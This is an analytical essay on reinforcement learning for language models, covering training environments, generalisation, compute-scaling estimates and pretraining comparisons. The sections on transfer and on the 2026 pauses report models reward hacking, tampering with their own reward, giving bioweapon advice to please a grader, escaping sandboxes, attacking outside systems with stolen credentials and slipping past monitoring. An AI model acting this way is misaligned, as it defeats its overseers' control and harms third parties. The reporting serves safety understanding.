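GRPO requires repeated attempts because it scores each rollout relative to others from the same starting point. If a lawyer wins a case, nobody can rerun the trial 15 times with different arguments to find out whether the closing speech made the difference. A company launch or an election campaign can't be rerun either, and the result takes months or years to arrive.

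For computer use, the obstacle is probably temporary. Developers can build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on, and Patel expects rapid progress once models can write accurate copies themselves. Nobody knows how to build a similar copy of a market or an electorate. A simulation would reward a model for persuading simulated customers, and how closely they resembled real customers would depend on what its builders already knew.

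### Who builds the practice tasks?

An RL environment is software in which a model can attempt a task and get a score. It contains a starting situation, such as a code repository with a missing feature, along with instructions, tools the model can use and a rule for deciding whether it succeeded. In January 2026, Kourabi and Dylan Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most of them young firms with fewer than 20 employees.

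A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even 500 would cost only $10 million, and a developer can reuse them for later models. Environments for professional work also need experts such as doctors, lawyers and accountants to design tasks, write example solutions and specify how to grade answers. These experts usually work through agencies, and Kourabi and Patel believe that one agency, Surge, has annual revenue of close to $1 billion.

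Coding tasks are easier to produce in bulk because programmers have left a record of their work. One automated pipeline began with 450,000 proposed changes to public code. It kept only changes that came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed afterwards, and that met other conditions. That left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Developers can also create tasks with known solutions by having a model insert bugs into working code.

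Demand for RL training work has grown quickly. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports an executive's statement that more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, involves RL, compared with probably less than a quarter six months earlier. That figure describes one supplier's orders, not how laboratories divide their compute. Pretraining on web text needs few contractors, so it would hardly appear in Scale's figures even if it were growing quickly. Scale's remaining customers may not be typical either, because several laboratories had mostly stopped using the company after Meta absorbed much of it, according to Kourabi and Patel. Kantrowitz takes the shift as a sign that traditional training has reached some limits, but OpenAI's base models improved faster than ever in the months that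 followed.

Money doesn't seem to be the tightest constraint, at least at the largest companies. In early 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Its automated reviewers flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and reward hacks and faulty configurations appeared faster than the company could fix them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. Irpan's old worry about labelling now applies to checking environments, because a flawed environment gives a wrong reward every time a model uses it.

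### Does training on checkable tasks help with anything else?

The cost of environments would matter much less if practice on a few thousand tasks made a model better at everything. Patel describes this as the labs' main bet. A model that has learned to plan, recover from mistakes and keep working for weeks in a simulated office might do the same in a real one.

Ilya Sutskever doubts that current methods generalise this well. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. That student wins competitions, but one who practised for only 100 hours and has a better feel for the subject will probably have the better career. Karpathy wrote the following month that RLVR sharply improves models' abilities in and near subjects where answers can be checked automatically, which leaves them excellent at some things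 and surprisingly poor at others.

Ord suspects that RL can improve a narrow skill to any level, but that the small amount of information in reward limits the breadth of what a model learns. DeepMind's Atari programs became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. GPT-3 and GPT-4, by contrast, had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL takes up more of training.

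Unlike the Atari programs, however, which started from nothing, a language model has broad knowledge that RL can draw on. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also questions whether pretraining generalises any better than RL. A web corpus contains examples of a huge number of tasks, so a model that seems to have generalised to a new task may only have trained on similar ones. If so, RL on a wide enough range of environments could appear to generalise just as well.

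Most of the evidence that might settle this is hard to interpret. Ho and Berg found gains on most benchmarks, including many well beyond mathematics and code, but those benchmarks mostly have clear answers too. GDPval, an OpenAI test of office tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer to measuring work without clear answers because human experts compare the model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 won or tied in 71% of comparisons. But laboratories now buy training environments for spreadsheets, slides and financial models, and Kourabi and Patel attribute the progress there directly to that training, so a high score may show only that developers trained the model on similar tasks.

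But some evidence suggests that training on one kind of task doesn't always help with others. In Karan and Du's comparison, RL on mathematics made the small Phi-3.5-mini model worse at programming. Chetan Rane, the Scale AI executive, told Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens", but that there are "fundamental limitations". Patel cites Dario Amodei's remark that models can get worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. He takes it as a hint that skills from short tasks don't fully transfer to long ones, though he admits that he may be reading too much into it. The remark may concern only how models handle long inputs.

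The clearest measured case of transfer involves cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments that it knew models could exploit, then put it in simulated situations unlike those tasks. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The notes to "the reviewer" were a smaller example of transfer, since they appeared in tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer.

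So RL can change a model's behavior far outside the tasks it trained on. But the tendency that transferred here, pursuing a high score by any means, may spread more easily than a skill like negotiation because it requires no new knowledge, while running a business requires a great deal. For skills, RL seems to transfer to related tasks, and nobody has shown it reaching distant ones. Better pretraining would then remain the main way to improve a model in areas where developers have no RL environments.

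### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At Anthropic, a test partner had left internet access on by mistake. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes how, when an early version of one Anthropic model couldn't solve a task, it found a stored password and used it to take control of an outside system.

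These were evaluations, not RL training, but both companies named their RL environments as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic hypothesizes that flaws in its training environments were partly responsible, and its experiment with the 80 exploitable environments supports this. The company also blames the design of the tests, in which the models were wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

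Both companies then stopped some of their RL.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (announced 18 August) | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic (announced 31 August) | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI (from 20 September) | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

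OpenAI's first pause brought a lasting increase in the computing power its RL work needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that checks every token its most capable models produce when they use tools in RL. The company estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two-week pause ended, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

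A month later, a model in training got past the new defences. While trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post, it used a gap in the network filtering to query an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

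OpenAI resumed RL training on 1 October. During the pause, it set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and they found several, including previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Its models now train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but they had not verified this.

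The interruptions were short compared with the pace of releases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its instructions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Longer stops are possible. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of both companies told the news site Axios in November that colleagues were discussing whether to halt training more advanced models, but neither company had announced a general halt.

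Relying on pretraining wouldn't necessarily spare a developer these delays, since Anthropic's two most recent postponements both applied to pretraining. In its October filing, Anthropic attributed the earlier one to the need to protect the model from theft, a risk that exists however a model is trained. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the later one, and reports that he would extend it beyond January if the company's security work had not progressed far enough.

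## Does more reinforcement-learning compute keep paying?

When a model learns very little from each reward, a developer can run more rollouts to collect more rewards, but this takes more compute. In October 2025, Ord argued that the gains available this way for little compute were nearly over. He estimated that an improvement the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL compute. RL already used a large part of some training budgets at the time.

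### Ord's estimate, step by step

OpenAI announced o1 with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME problems, one plotted against the compute used for RL and the other against the compute used to answer each question. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both are logarithmic, and Ord could see that each covers about a hundredfold range. A graph from the launch of o3 covers a longer range of RL compute.

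| Graph | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The lines are nearly straight, and Ord takes them to be the middle of longer S-shaped curves. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

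To compare RL with pretraining, Ord needs an exchange rate between inference and training. He cites estimates by the researcher Andy Jones and by Epoch AI that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about 100 times as much training compute. Putting the two steps together gives

$$\text{RL multiple} = (\text{inference multiple})^{2} = \left((\text{pretraining multiple})^{1.5}\right)^{2}$$

A pretraining multiple of 100, the old step between numbered GPTs, corresponds to an inference multiple of 1,000 and an RL multiple of 1,000,000.

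Ord checks the pattern against released models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which is consistent with the graphs. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. That fits the pattern if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5, so this comparison is partly circular.

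### Why the first reinforcement learning was nearly free

A tenfold increase in RL compute costs very little if RL is a tiny part of the budget. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL might have added 1% to the cost of pretraining, and o3's 10%. The table extends his arithmetic.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
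| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 100% (parity) | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2-fold |

If accuracy keeps rising along the same straight line, each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same improvement. Going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by 9%, while going from 100% to 1,000% multiplies it by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by almost ten.

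Ord thinks xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was the first to use about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A chart in the July 2025 launch video for its model Grok 4 seemed to show this. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that developers had by then increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training.

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by about half a million, which Ord rounds up to a million. xAI trained Grok 4 in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. Ord calculates that a training run a million times larger would need a million data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity. He allows that one more tenfold increase in RL might bring another jump in reasoning, but expects it to be the last to need relatively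 little compute.

A tenfold increase in RL compute can still be worth the money, even when it is expensive. By Ord's figures, it improves a model as much as having it generate three times as many tokens. If a developer spends T on training a model, half of it on RL, and I on running it for users, then ten times as much RL adds 4.5T, while tripling the tokens adds 2I. More RL is therefore cheaper if running the model costs more than 2.25 times as much as training it. Ord says that frontier developers already spend more on running models than on training them, so for a very popular model, more RL could remain the better option for a while.

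### How solid is the million?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is the fullest published reply. Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by using more inference, spending money on inference is often better than spending it on RL. But it doubts that anyone can conclude much about RL from a few points on graphs with no numbers on the x-axis.

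It also argues that better algorithms have probably made the curve steeper since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the cost. As an example of a better method, it cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), in which a newer recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable benchmarks. Those runs used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the gain may not fully carry over.

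Another objection concerns the explanation for the shallow slope. Ord linked it to the small amount of information in a reward, and a commenter on his essay pointed out that the link doesn't work as stated. Suppose accuracy rises with pretraining compute as *a* + *b* log₁₀ C, and RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same amount. Its accuracy is then

$$a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000} = (a - 4b) + b\log_{10} C$$

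This line lies further to the right but has the same slope, *b*, however large the constant inefficiency is. The line would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Longer rollouts could have this effect. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is halved. Ord accepted the objection and worked out this explanation in reply. It would account for a slope half as steep as pretraining's, but his estimate implies one a third as steep.

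The commenter also suspected that some of the flattening came from overfitting to a limited set of tasks, which developers can fix by collecting more tasks. They guessed that the exponent linking RL to pretraining would be between 1.5 and 2, compared with Ord's 3.

Small changes in the exponent have a very large effect on the answer:

| Assumption | RL compute for a gain the size of one GPT generation |
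|---|---|
| Ord's round numbers | 1,000,000 times |
| Slopes of 30 and 16.5 points, instead of exactly two to one | about 280,000 times |
| Exchange rate from the board game Hex (15 times the inference for each tenfold increase in training) | about 50,000 times |
| The commenter's exponent of 1.5 to 2 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| RL slope doubled by better algorithms | 1,000 times |

The Hex figure, which Irpan quoted in 2024, comes from the work by Jones that Ord cites for his exchange rate. It implies that a hundredfold increase in training corresponds to a 225-fold increase in inference, not a 1,000-fold one, so the estimate of a million seems to be near the top of the plausible range.

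Even by the lower estimates, though, RL takes a lot of compute. If a developer starts with equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute, increasing RL 1,000-fold would raise total training compute about 500-fold. Achieving the same gain through pretraining would take a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, which would raise the total about 50-fold. A developer with enough data would choose pretraining if those were the only options.

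### Paying to train and paying to run

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that comparing slopes misses the main reason to do RL. Inference helps a given model only up to some level, and more training can raise that level. With the same huge inference budget, GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4. He asked whether Ord would expect the purely pretrained version of Grok 4, given 100 times as much inference, to match the finished one, as the exchange rate between RL and inference seems to imply.

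An AIME graph that runs from 20% to 80% can't show this effect, because the model can already solve many of the problems. On a long task where a model succeeds once in hundreds of millions of attempts, no affordable amount of inference is enough. Epoch AI agrees, and cites many of METR's longer tasks as examples that models couldn't do with any amount of inference until they had more RL.

Ord agreed that RL makes much longer chains of thought worthwhile, but argued that they add a cost to every answer. He doubted that customers would accept this indefinitely. Many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI, and he estimated that an improvement equivalent to a GPT generation, achieved through inference alone, would cost them a thousand dollars a day.

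Falling costs weaken this argument. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. But developers achieve some of these savings by distilling large models into small ones, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

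Kokotajlo expected the next thousandfold increase in RL compute to help at least as much as the previous one, but to take longer because developers would have to increase their total budgets to pay for it.

### Curves with a ceiling

Ord's straight lines are meant to describe only part of a curve. Khatri and colleagues set out to measure the rest, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. They found that the pass rate R after compute C followed

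$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, the pass rate that training would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

| Compute | Share of the possible gain if B = 1 | If B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ of C_mid | 20% | 6% |
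| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times C_mid | 80% | 94% |
| 16 times C_mid | 94% | 99.6% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted values of B close to 2 in some of their comparisons. With B = 2, going from 4 to 16 times C_mid takes three times as much compute as reaching 4 times C_mid, and brings less than 6% of the possible gain.

In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding out 1,000 to measure the pass rate. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The run levelled off near 65% by 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the same part of the run predicted 100%.

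That run was large by the standards of published research. DeepSeek also used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL, on slower chips.

Khatri and colleagues also tested which choices raise the ceiling and which only help a model approach it sooner.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO, all relatives of GRPO) | Higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling up from 52% to 61% |
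| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Updating the model while other chips keep generating rollouts | Mostly speed |
| How to average the loss and normalise the advantages | Mostly speed |

Numerical precision matters because developers use different software to generate rollouts and to train on them. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the RL update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Higher precision reduces the mismatch.

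The table shows the effects of changing one thing in an ordinary recipe. The researchers also combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time. Most versions reached nearly the same performance ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. A good recipe can apparently compensate for one weak component. Recipes that looked better early in training sometimes ended up worse, so a laboratory that picks its method from short runs could choose the wrong one.

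The ceiling in the formula applies only to one base model and one set of training problems. When Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to a larger, sparse model from Meta's Llama 4 series, the ceiling was much higher. The larger model passed the smaller one's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Better pretraining can therefore make RL compute more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also found, in chess experiments, that longer pretraining kept improving pass@k for large k.

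### Straight line or S-curve?

It takes a long training run to tell whether scores follow a straight line or an S-curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B base model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both shapes to the scores from the first 200 steps, and both matched almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

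Scores for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. Scores for the model whose training included programming problems began to level off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them. Different formulas therefore fit best for two similar runs on the same base model. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less reliable for programming and planning.

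This is a problem for every long extrapolation, including Ord's. His graphs cover increases in compute of up to 10,000-fold, but the improvement he considers would require another millionfold increase. If performance reaches a ceiling before then, no amount of compute will produce that improvement with the same base model and tasks. But if developers keep improving both, his extrapolation may be too pessimistic.

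Developers' own claims don't settle whether more RL compute keeps improving models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's pass@1 and pass@16 scores improved in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training set. But the post doesn't report how much compute those steps took, which depends on the length of the rollouts. Meta penalised long reasoning during training. On some tests, including AIME, the model's reasoning first grew longer, then shrank to far fewer tokens, and later lengthened again. Such penalties are one way to keep growing rollouts from reducing the improvement per unit of compute.

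### More steps or more attempts?

Researchers who plot performance against RL compute also have to decide how to spend the extra compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide it into three parts:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here C is the total number of rollouts, B_p the number of problems in each batch, n the number of rollouts for each problem, and M the number of training steps. With 32 problems in each batch, a million rollouts are enough for about 2,000 steps at 16 rollouts per problem, or about 60 steps at 512 rollouts per problem.

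In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, a few rollouts per problem worked best for small compute budgets. As the budget grew, runs with few rollouts levelled off while those with more kept improving. A developer who trains for longer but keeps using 16 rollouts per problem may therefore find that RL stops improving the model sooner than necessary.

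Extra rollouts helped in different ways on easy and hard problems. On the easy set, problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, RL mostly made the model more consistent. On the hard set, problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, extra rollouts helped it find rare successes. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 rollouts have a 15% chance of including a success and 512 have a 99% chance.

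The benefit of more rollouts per problem also has a limit. On the easy problems, with 32 problems in each batch, using up to 2,048 rollouts per problem brought no improvement over 512. On the hard problems, the best number of rollouts per problem levelled off sooner. Cheng, Xie and colleagues expect such a limit when the base model and the set of problems are fixed. They compare it to making a pretrained model bigger without giving it more text.

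### Evidence from games

Google DeepMind has tested RL scaling over a wider range of compute, though not on language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted their formulas to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested the predictions at 10 and 100 times that amount.

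Average game scores were hard to predict because they don't rise smoothly as an agent learns. The researchers instead compared agents by which one scored higher on the same game levels, and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with that advantage outscores the one with less compute about four times in five.

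At 100 times the fitted range, both agents scored about 80 points below the prediction, a larger shortfall than at 10 times the range. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 120 points when the researchers used their formulas to set the model's size. One more large run could show whether gains are starting to slow. After 135 billion frames, the Craftax agent still scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result.

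Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single scaling law exists for all RL. In part of the Craftax range, a smaller network did better than a larger one when both had more compute, because the agents were losing one skill (fighting) while learning another (finding the way into a dungeon). A language model trained on many kinds of task at once could have similar problems, but these experiments don't show how often.

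### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning?

Whether a developer can still increase RL without greatly increasing its total budget depends on how much of that budget already goes to RL. The largest labs rarely disclose this share, and the available figures vary widely.

| Model | RL compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
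| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| Olmo 3 32B (late 2025) | less than 19% | 9 days for all later stages, 47 for the base model |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | more than 100% | Cursor's disclosure, reported second-hand |

The R1-Zero figure comes from Khatri and colleagues, who also report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and increased similarly from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

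*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the code-editor company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much RL as before on the same pretrained base, and that this RL took more compute than pretraining the base. The firm concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories in general. A specialised coding model is weak evidence for that, because RL overtakes pretraining sooner if the base model took little compute to train.

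In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling RL compute but were still optimising pretraining. OpenAI's loss on code then began to fall much faster, partly because of investment in compute, so RL's share of compute there may not have risen, even if its RL runs grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also predicts that the best share for RL doesn't always grow with the budget, but first rises and then falls.

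RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or money. Chips spend much of their time in RL generating rollouts, which uses their arithmetic units less fully than pretraining does. To estimate training costs, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and RL only 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, if a developer splits its GPU time equally between the two, RL accounts for only about a third of the FLOP but half the chip cost, because chips cost the same per hour either way.

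Once RL uses a large share of training compute, RL compute can't grow much faster than the total. OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in about seven months. If total training compute grows a hundredfold every three years, which Josh You of Epoch AI thinks might be feasible, and RL's share stays constant, the next tenfold increase would take about 18 months.

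## If reinforcement learning stood still, how much would better pretraining add?

RL could stand still in two ways. Developers might stop using rewards to train models to reason, and new models would then resemble GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released without that training. Or they might train each new base model with today's RL recipe and RL budget. Better pretraining would probably add much more in the second case.

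### GPT-4.5 as a test case

OpenAI was already selling reasoning models when it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as the company's largest model so far and credits its improvements to scaling unsupervised learning, "without reasoning". Outside experts guessed that it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters (Fortune, 2025). GPT-4.5 shows what happens without reasoning RL, but it still went through post-training, which for a chatbot usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

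Windows Report's *OpenAI released GPT-4.5, but it's not much of an upgrade from GPT-4o* reproduces OpenAI's own scores. The last column is calculated from them.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) | Share of the gap to o3-mini that GPT-4.5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 68% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 24% |
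| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | GPT-4o was already ahead |
| MMMLU (knowledge, in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | GPT-4o was already ahead |

GPT-4.5's AIME result is impressive for a model not trained to reason at length. It solved about 11 of the 30 problems, and GPT-4o solved about 3. But o3-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small, cheap reasoning model, solved about 26.

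GPT-4.5 did best on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly, more than GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini. Data Phoenix puts its hallucination rate on the same test at 37.1%, compared with 44% for o1, 59.8% for GPT-4o and 80.3% for o3-mini. Training o3-mini to reason had not made up for its lack of factual knowledge.

The programming results are harder to interpret because GPT-4.5 was far behind o3-mini on SWE-bench but ahead of it on SWE-Lancer, which values each job at what a client paid for it. GPT-4.5 completed jobs worth $186,125, compared with $89,625 for o3-mini. Reasoning RL therefore didn't guarantee better results on practical work, at least in a small model.

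In April 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1, another model without long reasoning, as a cheaper equivalent to GPT-4.5. Support for GPT-4.5 ended on 14 July, according to AI Stats. Epoch AI scores the two models almost identically on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 137.5 for GPT-4.1 and 137.6 for GPT-4.5, so customers had little reason to pay for the larger model. The early withdrawal of GPT-4.5 is weak evidence against pretraining, because GPT-4.1 may owe some of its quality to better pretraining methods.

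Giving GPT-4.5 the RL that produced o3 would have been a more informative experiment. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI hinted that it might build a reasoning model on GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't announced such a model.

GPT-5.5 is the nearest substitute because its base model predicts code about as well as GPT-4.5's, according to Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 an ECI score of 158.7, 21 points above GPT-4.5. RL and long reasoning probably explain most of the difference, though GPT-5.5 came out 14 months later and also had other improvements.

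### How fast would models improve without reasoning training?

The ECI also gives a rough estimate of how fast models improve without reasoning RL. Epoch AI finds that the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year.

If non-reasoning models had kept improving by 6 points a year after GPT-4.5, the best would have scored about 145 in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The reasoning model o3 had already passed that score in April 2025, with 147.1. On these figures, giving up reasoning RL in early 2025 would have cut the pace of progress by more than half but not stopped it.

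Comparing models from the same developer gives a smaller estimate of the initial gain from reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same base model. In July 2025, the "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 5.7 points higher than the ordinary version. Each gap equals about a year of progress at the rate for non-reasoning models.

Ho and Berg's estimate for early reasoning models leads to a similar figure. They estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. If compute grows a hundredfold every three years, a developer without RL would need 18 months to make up that gain. Epoch AI warns that this method ignores improvements in pretraining algorithms, so it may underestimate the gain from reasoning. More importantly, the estimate is for the first reasoning models, which used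 little RL. Developers have since used far more, so a model without RL would have further to catch up.

The figure of 6 points a year could be too low, because laboratories had less reason to get the most out of models that don't reason once reasoning models existed, and OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026 than during the years that Epoch's line covers. It could also be too high, because some of the later models on that line came out after o1, and their developers may have trained them on text from reasoning models.

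The date of the speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Either the fitted date is a little early, or something besides RL was already speeding up progress.

### The same reinforcement learning on a better base model

To measure what better pretraining adds when RL stays the same, researchers have to put many base models of different quality through identical RL. With models of commercial size, this would be far too expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess instead, where small models can learn to play and a program can check every move.

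The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Then they fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one, so the chain of thought consists entirely of chess moves. Finally, they trained them with RL on puzzles with one correct solution each. A model got a reward of 1 if it found every move in the solution and 0 otherwise.

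The team ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, starting from different points in their pretraining. From these 36 combinations they fitted a joint scaling law:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref, the reference amount of RL compute, is 10²⁰ FLOP. f gives the score after C_ref of RL, and g gives the number of points each further tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

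If RL compute is frozen at the reference amount, the logarithm is zero and only f remains. The researchers publish its constants:

$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

They also fitted a formula to the scores before RL, though less precisely. For puzzles of medium difficulty, the two formulas give the following results at three values of the loss.

| Pretraining loss | Solved before RL | Solved after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Added by RL (points) |
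|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4% | 9% | 5 |
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 |

Cutting the loss from 0.60 to 0.55 raises the final score by 5 points, and the next cut of the same size raises it by 10. The same amount of RL also improves the score more when it starts from a better base model. In chess, at least, small reductions in loss become more valuable as the loss approaches its minimum, and OpenAI expects the same for language. The researchers estimate that the minimum for chess is 0.412. The formula gives a score of 68% at that loss, so even the best possible predictor of human moves would fail many puzzles after this amount of RL.

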